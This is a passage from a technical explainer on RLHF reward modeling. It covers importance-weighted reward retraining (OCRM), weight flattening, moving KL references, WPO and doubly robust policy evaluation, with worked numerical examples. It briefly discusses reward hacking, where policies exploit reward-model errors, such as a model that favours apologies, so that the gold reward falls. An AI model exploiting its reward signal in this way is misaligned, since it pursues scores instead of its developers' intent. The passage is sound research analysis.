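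Suppose the policy's average score is 2.0, the better response scores 1.0 and the worse one 1.5. This ranking is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because both responses score below the average and training will tend to make both less likely.

Shang and colleagues used 13 public reward models to train four small language models with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. They also tried weighting each pair by the policy's probability of writing the two responses. The rank correlations below are between each measure and the gain in gold reward, and are calculated from their published results for each reward model.

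| Policy | Accuracy | Accuracy, weighted by policy probability | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy helped clearly for the two Llama policies and made little difference for the others. On Qwen it is nearly identical to ordinary accuracy, because worse responses seldom scored below the policy's average. None of the correlations reaches 0.4, and with 13 reward models a correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be distinguishable from chance. The reward models were also fairly similar in accuracy (78% to 86%), which makes any correlation harder to detect than among the 113 models in the best-of-16 test.

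A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy it trains. InternLM2-1.8B, which was 82.8% accurate on these pairs, gave OLMo a larger gain in gold reward than any other reward model did. But when Llama-3.2-1B was trained with it, the trained version won only 0.9% of comparisons with the untrained version, as judged by a GPT model. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the poor result with Llama, since it placed InternLM2-1.8B in a tie for eighth out of 13.

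Weighting by the policy's probabilities should make an offline test more like an on-policy one. If distribution shift alone explained why benchmarks predict so poorly, the correlations in the weighted column should have risen consistently, but two rose and two fell. Shang and colleagues conclude that responses the policy is unlikely to write are not the main reason for accuracy's weak predictions in this setting.

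The test is crude, however. The researchers weighted each response by its average probability per token (a geometric mean) so that long responses wouldn't have negligible weight. If two 300-token responses average 0.5 and 0.4 per token, their weights differ by a factor of 1.25, while their actual probabilities differ by a factor of about $10^{29}$. The weights also aren't importance weights, because the researchers didn't divide by the data policy's probability. Another form of shift does seem to matter. Accuracy measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts predicted the gains much less well, and the correlations were negative.

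### What accuracy protects against

If a reward model is inaccurate, high reward variance makes the policy learn the wrong behavior faster. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance on every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly.

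Policies trained with accurate reward models also usually reached the same gold reward with a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. With inaccurate reward models that produced fast early gains, the gold reward leveled off sooner and could then decline.

The experiments that make accuracy look unimportant mostly leave out this later stage. The correlations with reward variance come from the first epoch. Shang and colleagues trained for two passes over the prompts with a low learning rate, and Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any decline after it. A developer who trains briefly, or who can recognize the best checkpoint and stop there, can tolerate a less accurate reward model. Recognizing that checkpoint requires a trustworthy way to measure the quality of the policy's own responses.

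## Can reweighting old preference data correct the reward model?

Retraining a reward model with importance weights gives more influence to the old pairs that the current policy would be likely to generate. It needs no new responses or labels, and with enough data it finds the best fit for the current policy even if the reward model is misspecified. But for language models, the exact weights vary so much that a few pairs determine the result. The main method of this kind shrinks the weights until they are almost equal. It produces better policies, but most of the gain seems to come from a change to the KL penalty.

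### The weighted loss

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a prompt and $p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$ the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. If the current policy $\pi$ writes both responses, a labeled pair occurs with probability

$$P(x)\;\pi(y_w\mid x)\;\pi(y_l\mid x)\;p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x).$$

The same formula with $\mu$ in place of $\pi$ gives its probability in the old dataset. Dividing the first by the second cancels the prompt and the label, which leaves the product of the two responses' importance weights:

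$$w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Ackermann and colleagues multiply the usual loss on each old pair by this factor:

$$L_\pi(\hat r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The average runs over the data policy's pairs, but it equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's pairs.

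Weighting helps, for example, with the earlier reward model that scores a response as $\theta$ times its length. The current policy writes 200 or 300 words equally often. Suppose 1% of the data policy's responses have 300 words and the rest are split evenly between 100 and 200. Ordinary training gives $\theta \approx 0.92$, because pairs of 100-word and 200-word responses dominate the data. Weighted training ignores every pair with a 100-word response and multiplies the loss on pairs of 200-word and 300-word responses by about 50. It gives $\theta = -0.5$, the right value for the current policy.

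That result assumes unlimited data. Among 1,000 pairs, only about ten contain one 200-word response and one 300-word response. The standard error of $\theta$ is then about 0.66, and the estimate has the wrong sign about a fifth of the time.

The derivation also assumes that the labeling rule is the same for old and new responses, as discussed earlier, and that the data policy can write any response the current policy can. Language models satisfy the second assumption in principle, but a finite dataset may still lack some kinds of response.

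Finally, the developer must know the data policy's probabilities, a requirement Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. A developer who generated the pairs with a saved model can compute these probabilities, but UltraFeedback contains responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities OpenAI doesn't publish. The calculation should also reflect the sampling settings. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their dataset at a temperature of 1.0 and the policy's training responses at 0.7. The lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, so weights that ignore the difference are calculated for a slightly different policy from the one in training.

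### How many pairs are left

The *effective sample size* is the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision as a weighted sample. If the losses vary about equally at every weight, the variance of their weighted average is proportional to $\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. For $n$ unweighted examples that factor is $1/n$, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]} = \frac{n}{C^2},$$

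where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. In the example with types A, B and C at $\beta = 0.1$, $C$ is 5.40, so 1,000 single responses are worth about 34. A pair's weight is the product of two such weights, which replaces $C^2$ with $C^4$. That makes 1,000 pairs worth about 1.

Most of this loss comes from pairs of two Cs, which have a weight of 2,882 but occur only once in 10,000 pairs. These pairs are no use for training the reward model here, because both responses deserve the same score. If we count only pairs of different types, the 1,000 old pairs are equivalent to about 14 pairs from the trained policy, while 1,000 pairs from that policy would include 559 pairs of different types. About eight old pairs of B and C account for 74% of the weight of the old pairs of different types.

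An effective sample size calculated from the data can also be too high if the dataset lacks the pairs that would have the largest weights. A typical sample of 1,000 pairs contains no pair of two Cs, so the formula would give about 23 instead of 1.

The problem is much worse for long text, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the current policy makes each token of a response 5% more probable than the data policy did. Over 106 tokens, the maximum length in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the response's weight is $1.05^{106} \approx 176$. A pair of such responses has a weight of about 31,000. Over 300 tokens, a single response's weight is about 2.3 million.

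If the logarithm of the weight $w$ is approximately normal, then $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and $n$ old pairs provide roughly as much information as $n\,e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$ new ones. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, it would take about $2\times10^{17}$ old pairs to match one new pair. The policies that Ono and colleagues trained reached about 100 nats before their gold reward peaked.

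### Making the weights less extreme

Practical methods accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. *Clipping* replaces every weight above a limit $c$ with $c$. *Flattening* raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. *Relative weights*, which Yamada and colleagues introduced in 2011, divide by a mixture of the two policies:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{\pi}{\alpha\,\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\pi} = \frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}.$$

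Full weighting corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. For smaller values, a weight can't exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 for $\alpha = 0.9$.

All three methods fit the reward model to a mix of responses somewhere between the data policy's and the current policy's. The table shows that mix for single responses in the A/B/C example, where the current policy writes C 54% of the time.

| Weighting | Weight of C | Share of C in the weighted data | 1,000 responses are worth |
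|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Full | 53.7 | 54% | 34 |
| Clipped at 10 | 10 | 18% | 229 |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 8.6 | 15% | 276 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.5$ | 7.3 | 11% | 461 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.001$ | 1.004 | 1% | 1,000 |

Flattening has an exact interpretation when the data policy is also the reference policy and the current policy is the optimum for a penalty $\beta$. The weighted data then follow

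$$\mu\,w^\eta \;\propto\; \mu\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\hat r/\beta\big),$$

which is the optimal policy for a penalty of $\beta/\eta$. A power of 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore fits the reward model to the milder policy for $\beta = 0.2$, which writes C 11% of the time. (Doubly robust estimators, the subject of the next section, use weights in another way, to correct a model's predictions.)

### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

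Ackermann and colleagues built a training method on the weighted loss and named it Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update. That would be too expensive, so the method works in stages:

1. Sample pairs from the fine-tuned starting model, label them, and train a reward model in the ordinary way.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 generated responses.
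3. Compute the probability of each old response under the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the old pairs with the resulting weights.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value network and optimizer, and return to step 2.

#### The theoretical case

The method's main theorem applies to full weights. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on $N$ pairs, and $\theta^*$ the best parameters for the current policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

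$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W\,C_\ell\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

$W$ is the largest possible pair weight, $C_\ell$ is the largest possible loss on a pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model could fit random labels. Both terms shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted estimate is consistent.

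The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. In the A/B/C example, $W = 2{,}882$, and if scores range from −1 to 1, $C_\ell = 2.13$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 278,496 pairs, the size of the dataset in the experiments, the bound's second term alone is about 32. The loss can't exceed 2.13, so the bound guarantees nothing. Flattening makes $W$ small, but the theorem then applies to the flattened mix of responses instead of the current policy's.

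To support their claim that more data won't remove the error of ordinary training, Ackermann and colleagues bound the excess loss of the ordinary estimate $\hat\theta$ over the weighted one:

$$L_\pi(\hat\theta) - L_\pi(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; \big[L_\pi(\hat\theta) - L_\mu(\hat\theta)\big] + \big[L_\mu(\theta^*) - L_\pi(\theta^*)\big].$$

The paper's claim that both brackets become positive whenever the policies differ does not follow from the definition of the minimizers. Each bracket compares one set of parameters on two distributions, but a minimizer is only guaranteed to do at least as well as other parameters on the same distribution.

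A correctly specified reward model provides a counterexample. Suppose the two responses in each of the data policy's pairs have equal true rewards, while those in each of the current policy's pairs differ by 3 points. With the true parameters, the expected loss is 0.69 on the old pairs and 0.19 on the new ones, because the new choices are easier to predict. If unlimited data bring both estimates to the true parameters, the first bracket is −0.50, the second is +0.50, and their sum is zero. Even a positive sum would be little evidence of excess loss, because the sum is only an upper limit on it.

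The conclusion still holds for a misspecified model whose best parameters differ between the two policies. In the original length example, ordinary training on pairs of 200 and 300 words leaves the loss 0.27 above the minimum, no matter how much data is used. The case for reweighting therefore depends on how misspecified real reward models are.

#### Results

Ackermann and colleagues used full weights in the toy problem with points in a plane. Each retraining made the small reward model more accurate near the current policy, and after three stages the policy was close to optimal. This is good evidence that weighting works when the responses are simple and the model is clearly misspecified.

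In the language model experiments, they used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the pairs and to compare the final policy's responses with reference responses. The table gives win rates on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and on short AlpacaFarm instructions.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
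|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 76.1% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 87.7% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 89.6% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

Three-stage OCRM beat ordinary policy training in all six settings, by 3 to 28 points. Only the first column averages several runs; its three runs had standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM. The improvement also appeared with smaller preference datasets. When GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold reward, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The two extra rounds of reward modeling increased total training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

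Another baseline also retrained the reward model without new human labels. It sampled ten responses to each prompt from the current policy, grouped those with the same meaning, and marked a response from the largest group as preferred. On Pythia 1B it reached 57.1%, below PPO, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points.

### What produced the improvement?

OCRM makes several changes at once, and a further experiment with Pythia 1B separates the effects of some of them. The experiment used one run per method, so its PPO result differs from the average above.

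| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset value network and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points. That is most of the improvement from the full method, which gained 9.0 points in two stages and 12.1 in three. The 1.1-point difference after two stages is well within the variation between runs. The 4.2-point difference after three stages gives more reason to think the rest of the method helps.

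In all their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to a power of 0.001, which made them almost equal. A log weight of 100 means that a pair is about $10^{43}$ times as probable under the current policy as under the one that generated the data, yet the exponent alone reduces its weight to $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$. They also used relative weights with $\alpha = 0.9$, which limit the weight to 10 before the exponent, so the final factor can't exceed $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$. Very improbable pairs can still lose some influence, since a log weight of −100 gives a factor of about 0.9.

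They justify the power of 0.001 by noting that it roughly turns a product over 106 tokens into a geometric mean per token. But an exact geometric mean would need a power of $1/106$, or about 0.009, which is nine times as large. Under the earlier interpretation of flattening, a power of 0.001 with their penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ fits the reward model to the optimal policy for $\beta = 50$, which would hardly differ from the starting model.

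The correction may not be responsible for the improvement, because win rates did not rise with its strength. In a separate comparison, raising the weights to powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. A power of 0.03 turns a log weight of 100 into a factor of 20, but the policy did no better than at 0.001, where the weights are nearly equal. The theory also favors frequent retraining, but less frequent retraining worked better. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that PPO's value network needs time to recover after each reset.

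Ackermann and colleagues don't report a control in which the reward model is retrained on the old pairs with equal weights. Retraining alone could help, because a new reward model may make different errors, and a policy that learned to exploit the old model's errors might no longer benefit from them. For the language models, they also don't report whether the reweighted reward model ranks the current policy's responses more accurately. Their results show that the whole procedure helps, but not how much the weights contribute.

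#### Moving the reference without reweighting

In the lead researcher's next project, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a fixed, unweighted reward model and periodically reset the KL reference to the current policy. They describe this as the same procedure as the moving-reference baseline in the OCRM experiments.

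| Policy | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with a moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

These are again win rates on TL;DR summaries under the gold reward. The 78.1% for Pythia 1B is higher than OCRM's 73.6%, but the comparison isn't exact because the newer experiments used a different algorithm and a tuned KL penalty, while the OCRM experiments used a default penalty.

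In theory, moving the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Each stage multiplies the previous policy by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, so after $k$ complete stages the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(k\hat r/\beta)$. This is the optimum for a fixed reference and a penalty of $\beta/k$. In one test of this equivalence, runs with and without a moving reference scored similarly on the reward model, but the gold reward was significantly higher with the moving reference. Gradually weakening the penalty helped less than moving the reference.

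Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. After the score levels off within a stage, further training moves the policy toward flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the score. During this phase, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses, measured with gold labels, fell even though the reward model hadn't changed.

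Their explanation is that a very sharp peak in the score is probably a mistake. Suppose the true reward of two similar responses differs by at most 0.5, but the reward model's scores differ by more than 3. The model must then be too confident about that pair. If such pairs make up a share $s$ of the policy's pairs, the excess loss is at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(3)-\sigma(0.5)\big)^2\, s \approx 0.22\,s.$$

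Their proof that flat regions contain fewer such pairs assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. They also warn that a reward model could be wrong in some flat regions. Still, penalizing steep gradients directly worked better than a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, where it raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy from 52.8% to 59.2%.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes changing the reward model without using importance weights. In one example, a reward model had learned to score apologies highly. The policy's internal activations differed between responses that exploited such errors and normal responses. The proposed reward model therefore receives those activations as feedback and adapts to them as the policy changes.

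### Weighting without the data policy's probabilities

Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$. It does not divide by the data policy's probabilities, so it can use responses from models whose probabilities are unknown.

They justify the weights with a thought experiment in which the current policy generates endless pairs of responses, and only pairs that already appear in the dataset with a label are kept. Among the kept pairs, each distinct pair appears in proportion to its probability under the current policy.

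This argument depends on treating the dataset as a fixed list, but the data policy determined which responses it contains. Responses that policy favored appear more often, so they count once through their frequency and again through their weight. Ackermann and colleagues point out that leaving out the denominator gives a correct adjustment only if the data policy was uniform. If A, B and C were single responses, the weighted data would contain 24% A, 74% B and 3% C, whereas the current policy writes them 8%, 38% and 54% of the time. The method emphasizes responses that both policies are likely to write, so it does little to raise C's share.

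As with importance weights, multiplying token probabilities over a long response would produce tiny and extremely variable weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They also divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that position, $\sum_v \pi(v)^2$. If ten tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1 and so does the average, which makes the adjusted weight 1. Without this step, a typical response would lose weight wherever the policy had many reasonable ways to continue.

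They trained on UltraFeedback, and an AI judge compared the models' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusting for length. Averaged over five runs, reweighting raised the win rate from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-Instruct. Without the adjustment for uncertain positions, Mistral's win rate was 22.0%.

These gains probably don't come from simulating the current policy's data. A correction for distribution shift needs to weight each pair by the probabilities of both responses, but weighting only by the rejected response's probability worked about as well as the full method. Weighting only by the chosen response's probability was usually worse than DPO. The weights may help mainly because they reduce how much DPO lowers the probability of responses that the policy is already unlikely to write.

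The benefit is also inconsistent. Ackermann and colleagues tested the method in six settings. It raised DPO's win rate in three, including from 43.7% to 47.0% on Pythia 1B summaries, and lowered it in the other three. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which uses the method for speech, notes that it changes each pair's weight but keeps DPO's relative objective. Training can therefore still succeed by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

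### Do weights have any effect in large networks?

A more general objection is that reweighting may have little lasting effect on networks that can fit all their training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights as extreme as 256 to 1 in favor of either class. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but their effect disappeared after enough passes over the data. Networks trained with different weights then made the same prediction on 82% of test images, close to the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting points.

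Weights affect which errors a model avoids when it can't avoid them all. The length model can't fit both long and short responses, so the weights affect which it fits better. There is no such tradeoff for a network that ranks every training pair correctly, because it can keep reducing the loss on every pair by widening the gaps between scores.

The shape of the loss explains why even large weights fade. When the margin $m$ between two scores is large, the reward model's loss is approximately $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ only shifts the margin:

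$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6, which becomes negligible as margins grow. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains this fading effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that the loss function is partly responsible. With a loss that falls more slowly, such as $1/m$, a weight of 100 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 100, and this effect doesn't fade as margins grow. The paper finds that weighting works better with losses of this kind, even in very large networks.

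Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but the strength of the penalty then determined how much the importance weights mattered. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also describes stopping training early as a way to preserve the effect.

Developers usually stop training reward models early anyway. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognize paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to lose their influence, while such training usually takes three or four. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained their reward models for a single pass. Human labels are also inconsistent, so a reward model would have to memorize many arbitrary choices to fit all of them. The risk that weights lose their influence therefore arises mainly when a developer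 reuses a small dataset many times.

Byrd and Lipton suggest subsampling the data instead of weighting it, because subsampling did change what their networks learned. To reproduce the current policy's mix exactly, a developer would keep each pair with a probability proportional to its weight, so that only the pairs with the largest weight are certain to stay. In the A/B/C example, this would keep on average 0.35 pairs out of every 1,000.

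## What does a doubly robust estimate add?

A reward model's average score for a trained policy is usually too high, and old labels can help estimate by how much. A doubly robust estimate adds a correction to that average score, computed from labels on the data policy's responses. With enough labels, the estimate is right if either the reward model or the assumed probabilities of the data policy are right. But the correction uses importance weights, which make it very noisy for long responses, and clipping the weights makes it very small instead. Labels on the trained policy's own responses need no weights, and a few hundred can be enough.

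### Three estimates of a new policy's quality

Collecting human feedback after every round of training is expensive. Bhargava and Jain (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, ask whether feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another model. For simplicity, suppose that each label is a number equal to the true reward $r^*$. The data policy $\mu$ generated $n$ labeled responses, and we want to estimate the new policy's true average reward, $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]$.

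The *direct method* trusts the reward model and averages its scores over the new policy's responses:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r].$$

*Importance sampling* ignores the reward model and reweights the old labels:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w_i\, r_i, \qquad \hat w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(y_i\mid x_i)},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the developer's estimate of the data policy's probabilities. The *doubly robust estimator* starts with the direct estimate and uses the weights only to correct it:

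$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Statisticians developed doubly robust estimation for incomplete data. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) used it for regressions in which some variables are missing for some people. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied it to decisions such as which advertisement to show, where records include the outcome of only the action taken.

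In the example with response types A, B and C, the direct estimate is the trained policy's average score, 0.799. Labels on A and B match their scores, so they add nothing to the correction. Each label on C is 0.8 below its score and has a weight of 53.7. Because C makes up 1% of the data, the average correction is $0.01 \times 53.7 \times (-0.8) = -0.429$. Adding the correction to the direct estimate, using unrounded values, gives 0.369, the policy's true reward.

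### Why the two errors multiply

Let $e = \hat r - r^*$ be the reward model's error. The average correction is $-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat w\,e]$, and since $\mu\cdot\pi/\hat\mu = \pi\cdot\mu/\hat\mu$, it can also be written as an average over the new policy's responses. The bias of the doubly robust estimate is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}\,e\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[e\,\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}\Big)\Big].$$

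Each response's contribution to the doubly robust estimate's bias is the reward model's error multiplied by the relative error in the data policy's estimated probability. If either error is zero for every response, the bias is zero. The direct method's bias is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$, and importance sampling's is $-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*(1-\mu/\hat\mu)]$.

Suppose the developer mistakenly uses 0.02 instead of 0.01 for C's data probability, and 0.38 instead of 0.39 for B's. This halves C's weight and therefore the correction.

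| Estimate | Correct probabilities | C's probability taken as 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Importance sampling | 0.369 | 0.322 |
| Doubly robust | 0.369 | 0.584 |

If the reward model were correct, the doubly robust estimate would be 0.369 in both columns. When the reward model and the weights are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is closer to the truth than the direct estimate but further from it than importance sampling. This is because the error in C's weight is multiplied by C's true reward, 0.2, in importance sampling, and by the reward model's error on C, 0.8, in the doubly robust estimate.

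Underestimating a probability can do much more harm. If the developer took C's probability to be 0.001, the factor $1-\mu/\hat\mu$ would be −9, and the doubly robust estimate would be −3.5, although no response has a true reward below 0.2. Multiplying the reward model's error by this factor makes it smaller only if the factor is between −1 and 1. In a 106-token response, underestimating every token's probability by only 1% makes $\mu/\hat\mu$ about 2.9, which multiplies the reward model's error by −1.9.

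Such errors occur in practice. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compared two copies of Llama 3.3 70B that differed only in their random seed. Every weight should have been 1, for an effective sample size of 100%, but the weights computed from the models' reported probabilities gave 26%. Possible causes include differences in tokenization and inconsistent API results.

### How noisy the correction is

A correction that is right on average can be far off in a single dataset. About 37% of samples of 100 responses from the data policy contain no C, and the estimate then stays at 0.799. About another 37% contain exactly one C, which gives an estimate of 0.369, and two Cs give −0.060. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.43, which is larger than the policy's true reward.

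Importance sampling has a standard deviation of only 0.11 here, compared with 0.43 for the doubly robust estimate. Dudík and colleagues show that the noise from weighting grows with the squared reward in importance sampling and with the reward model's squared error in the doubly robust estimate, so either estimate can be the noisier one. The doubly robust estimate is noisier here because the reward model does worse on C than a constant prediction of zero would. That result depends on where the reward scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward and every reward model score would raise importance sampling's standard deviation to 0.64 and leave the doubly robust estimate's at 0.43.

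The doubly robust method works well when the weights are bounded and the reward model is reasonable. Dudík and colleagues turned nine classification datasets into decision problems by choosing one class at random for each example and revealing only whether it was correct. They then estimated a classifier's error rate from this data. The direct method, with a simple linear model, was off by 6 to 28 percentage points, while importance sampling and the doubly robust estimate each had a bias of less than 1 point. The doubly robust estimate had a lower root mean squared error than importance sampling on seven datasets, the same error on one and a slightly higher error on the last. The gain was sometimes much larger when they used these estimates to train new classifiers. On a dataset of handwritten digits, one algorithm's error rate fell from 64% with importance sampling to 9% with the doubly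 robust estimate.

The datasets had at most 26 classes, so no weight exceeded 26, and the researchers knew the probabilities exactly. Neither condition usually holds for responses of a hundred tokens or more.

### A version for comparisons

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the estimator to pairwise comparisons and call the resulting training method DRPO (doubly robust preference optimization). They assume that the reference policy wrote both responses in each labeled pair, so $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same here. They estimate the probability that people prefer a response from the new policy to one from the reference policy:

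$$p^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[g^*(x,y,y')\big],$$

where $g^*(x,y,y')$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. This definition doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model, so it still makes sense if preferences go in circles.

Let $\hat g$ be a model of these preference probabilities. For a labeled pair $(y_1,y_2)$, let $z$ be 1 if the labeler chose $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The pair contributes

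$$\frac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_1)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_2)\big]\Big) \;+\; \frac12\big(\hat w(y_1)-\hat w(y_2)\big)\big(z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big),$$

and the estimate is the average over all pairs.

The first part is the direct method, in which the new policy generates new responses and the preference model predicts how often each would beat the two old ones. The second part is the correction, and its last factor is the difference between the labeler's choice and the prediction. If $y_1$ wins despite a prediction that it would lose, and the new policy is more likely than the reference policy to generate responses like $y_1$, the estimate rises. If both responses have the same weight, the comparison has no effect on the correction.

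Retraining a reward model for the new policy's pairs requires multiplying two weights, one for each response. In the doubly robust estimate, each weight covers only one response, because the response it is compared with still comes from the reference policy. This reduces the noise considerably, but the noise can still be severe.

With Bradley-Terry preferences in the A/B/C example, the direct method estimates that the trained policy beats the data policy 57.7% of the time, but the true figure is 47.4%. The correction removes this error on average. However, a single pair of C and A changes the sum by −17.3 if the labeler prefers A and by +9.5 if the labeler prefers C, even though the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1.

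#### What the theory guarantees

Xu and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\psi^*)}{n} + O\Big(\frac{\|\hat g-g^*\|}{n}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{\|\hat\mu/\mu-1\|}{n}\Big) + O\Big(\|\hat\mu/\mu-1\|^2\,\|\hat g-g^*\|^2\Big).$$

Here $\psi^*$ is a pair's contribution when both models are correct, and the norms are root mean squared errors. The first three terms approach zero as the number of labeled pairs $n$ grows. The last term doesn't depend directly on $n$, but it is zero if either model is correct, a property called double robustness.

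The estimator is also *semiparametrically efficient* when both models are nearly right, meaning that its mean squared error approaches $\mathrm{Var}(\psi^*)/n$, the lowest achievable for a broad class of estimators. This requires both models' errors to shrink to zero and the product of those errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. For example, each could shrink like $n^{-1/3}$, which is slower than usual for a simple statistical model but realistic for a flexible one.

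An efficient estimate has the lowest achievable error, but that error may still be too large to be useful, because $\mathrm{Var}(\psi^*)$ grows with the average squared importance weight. The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded, and the constants in the $O$ terms grow with the bound.

#### Tests with deliberately wrong models

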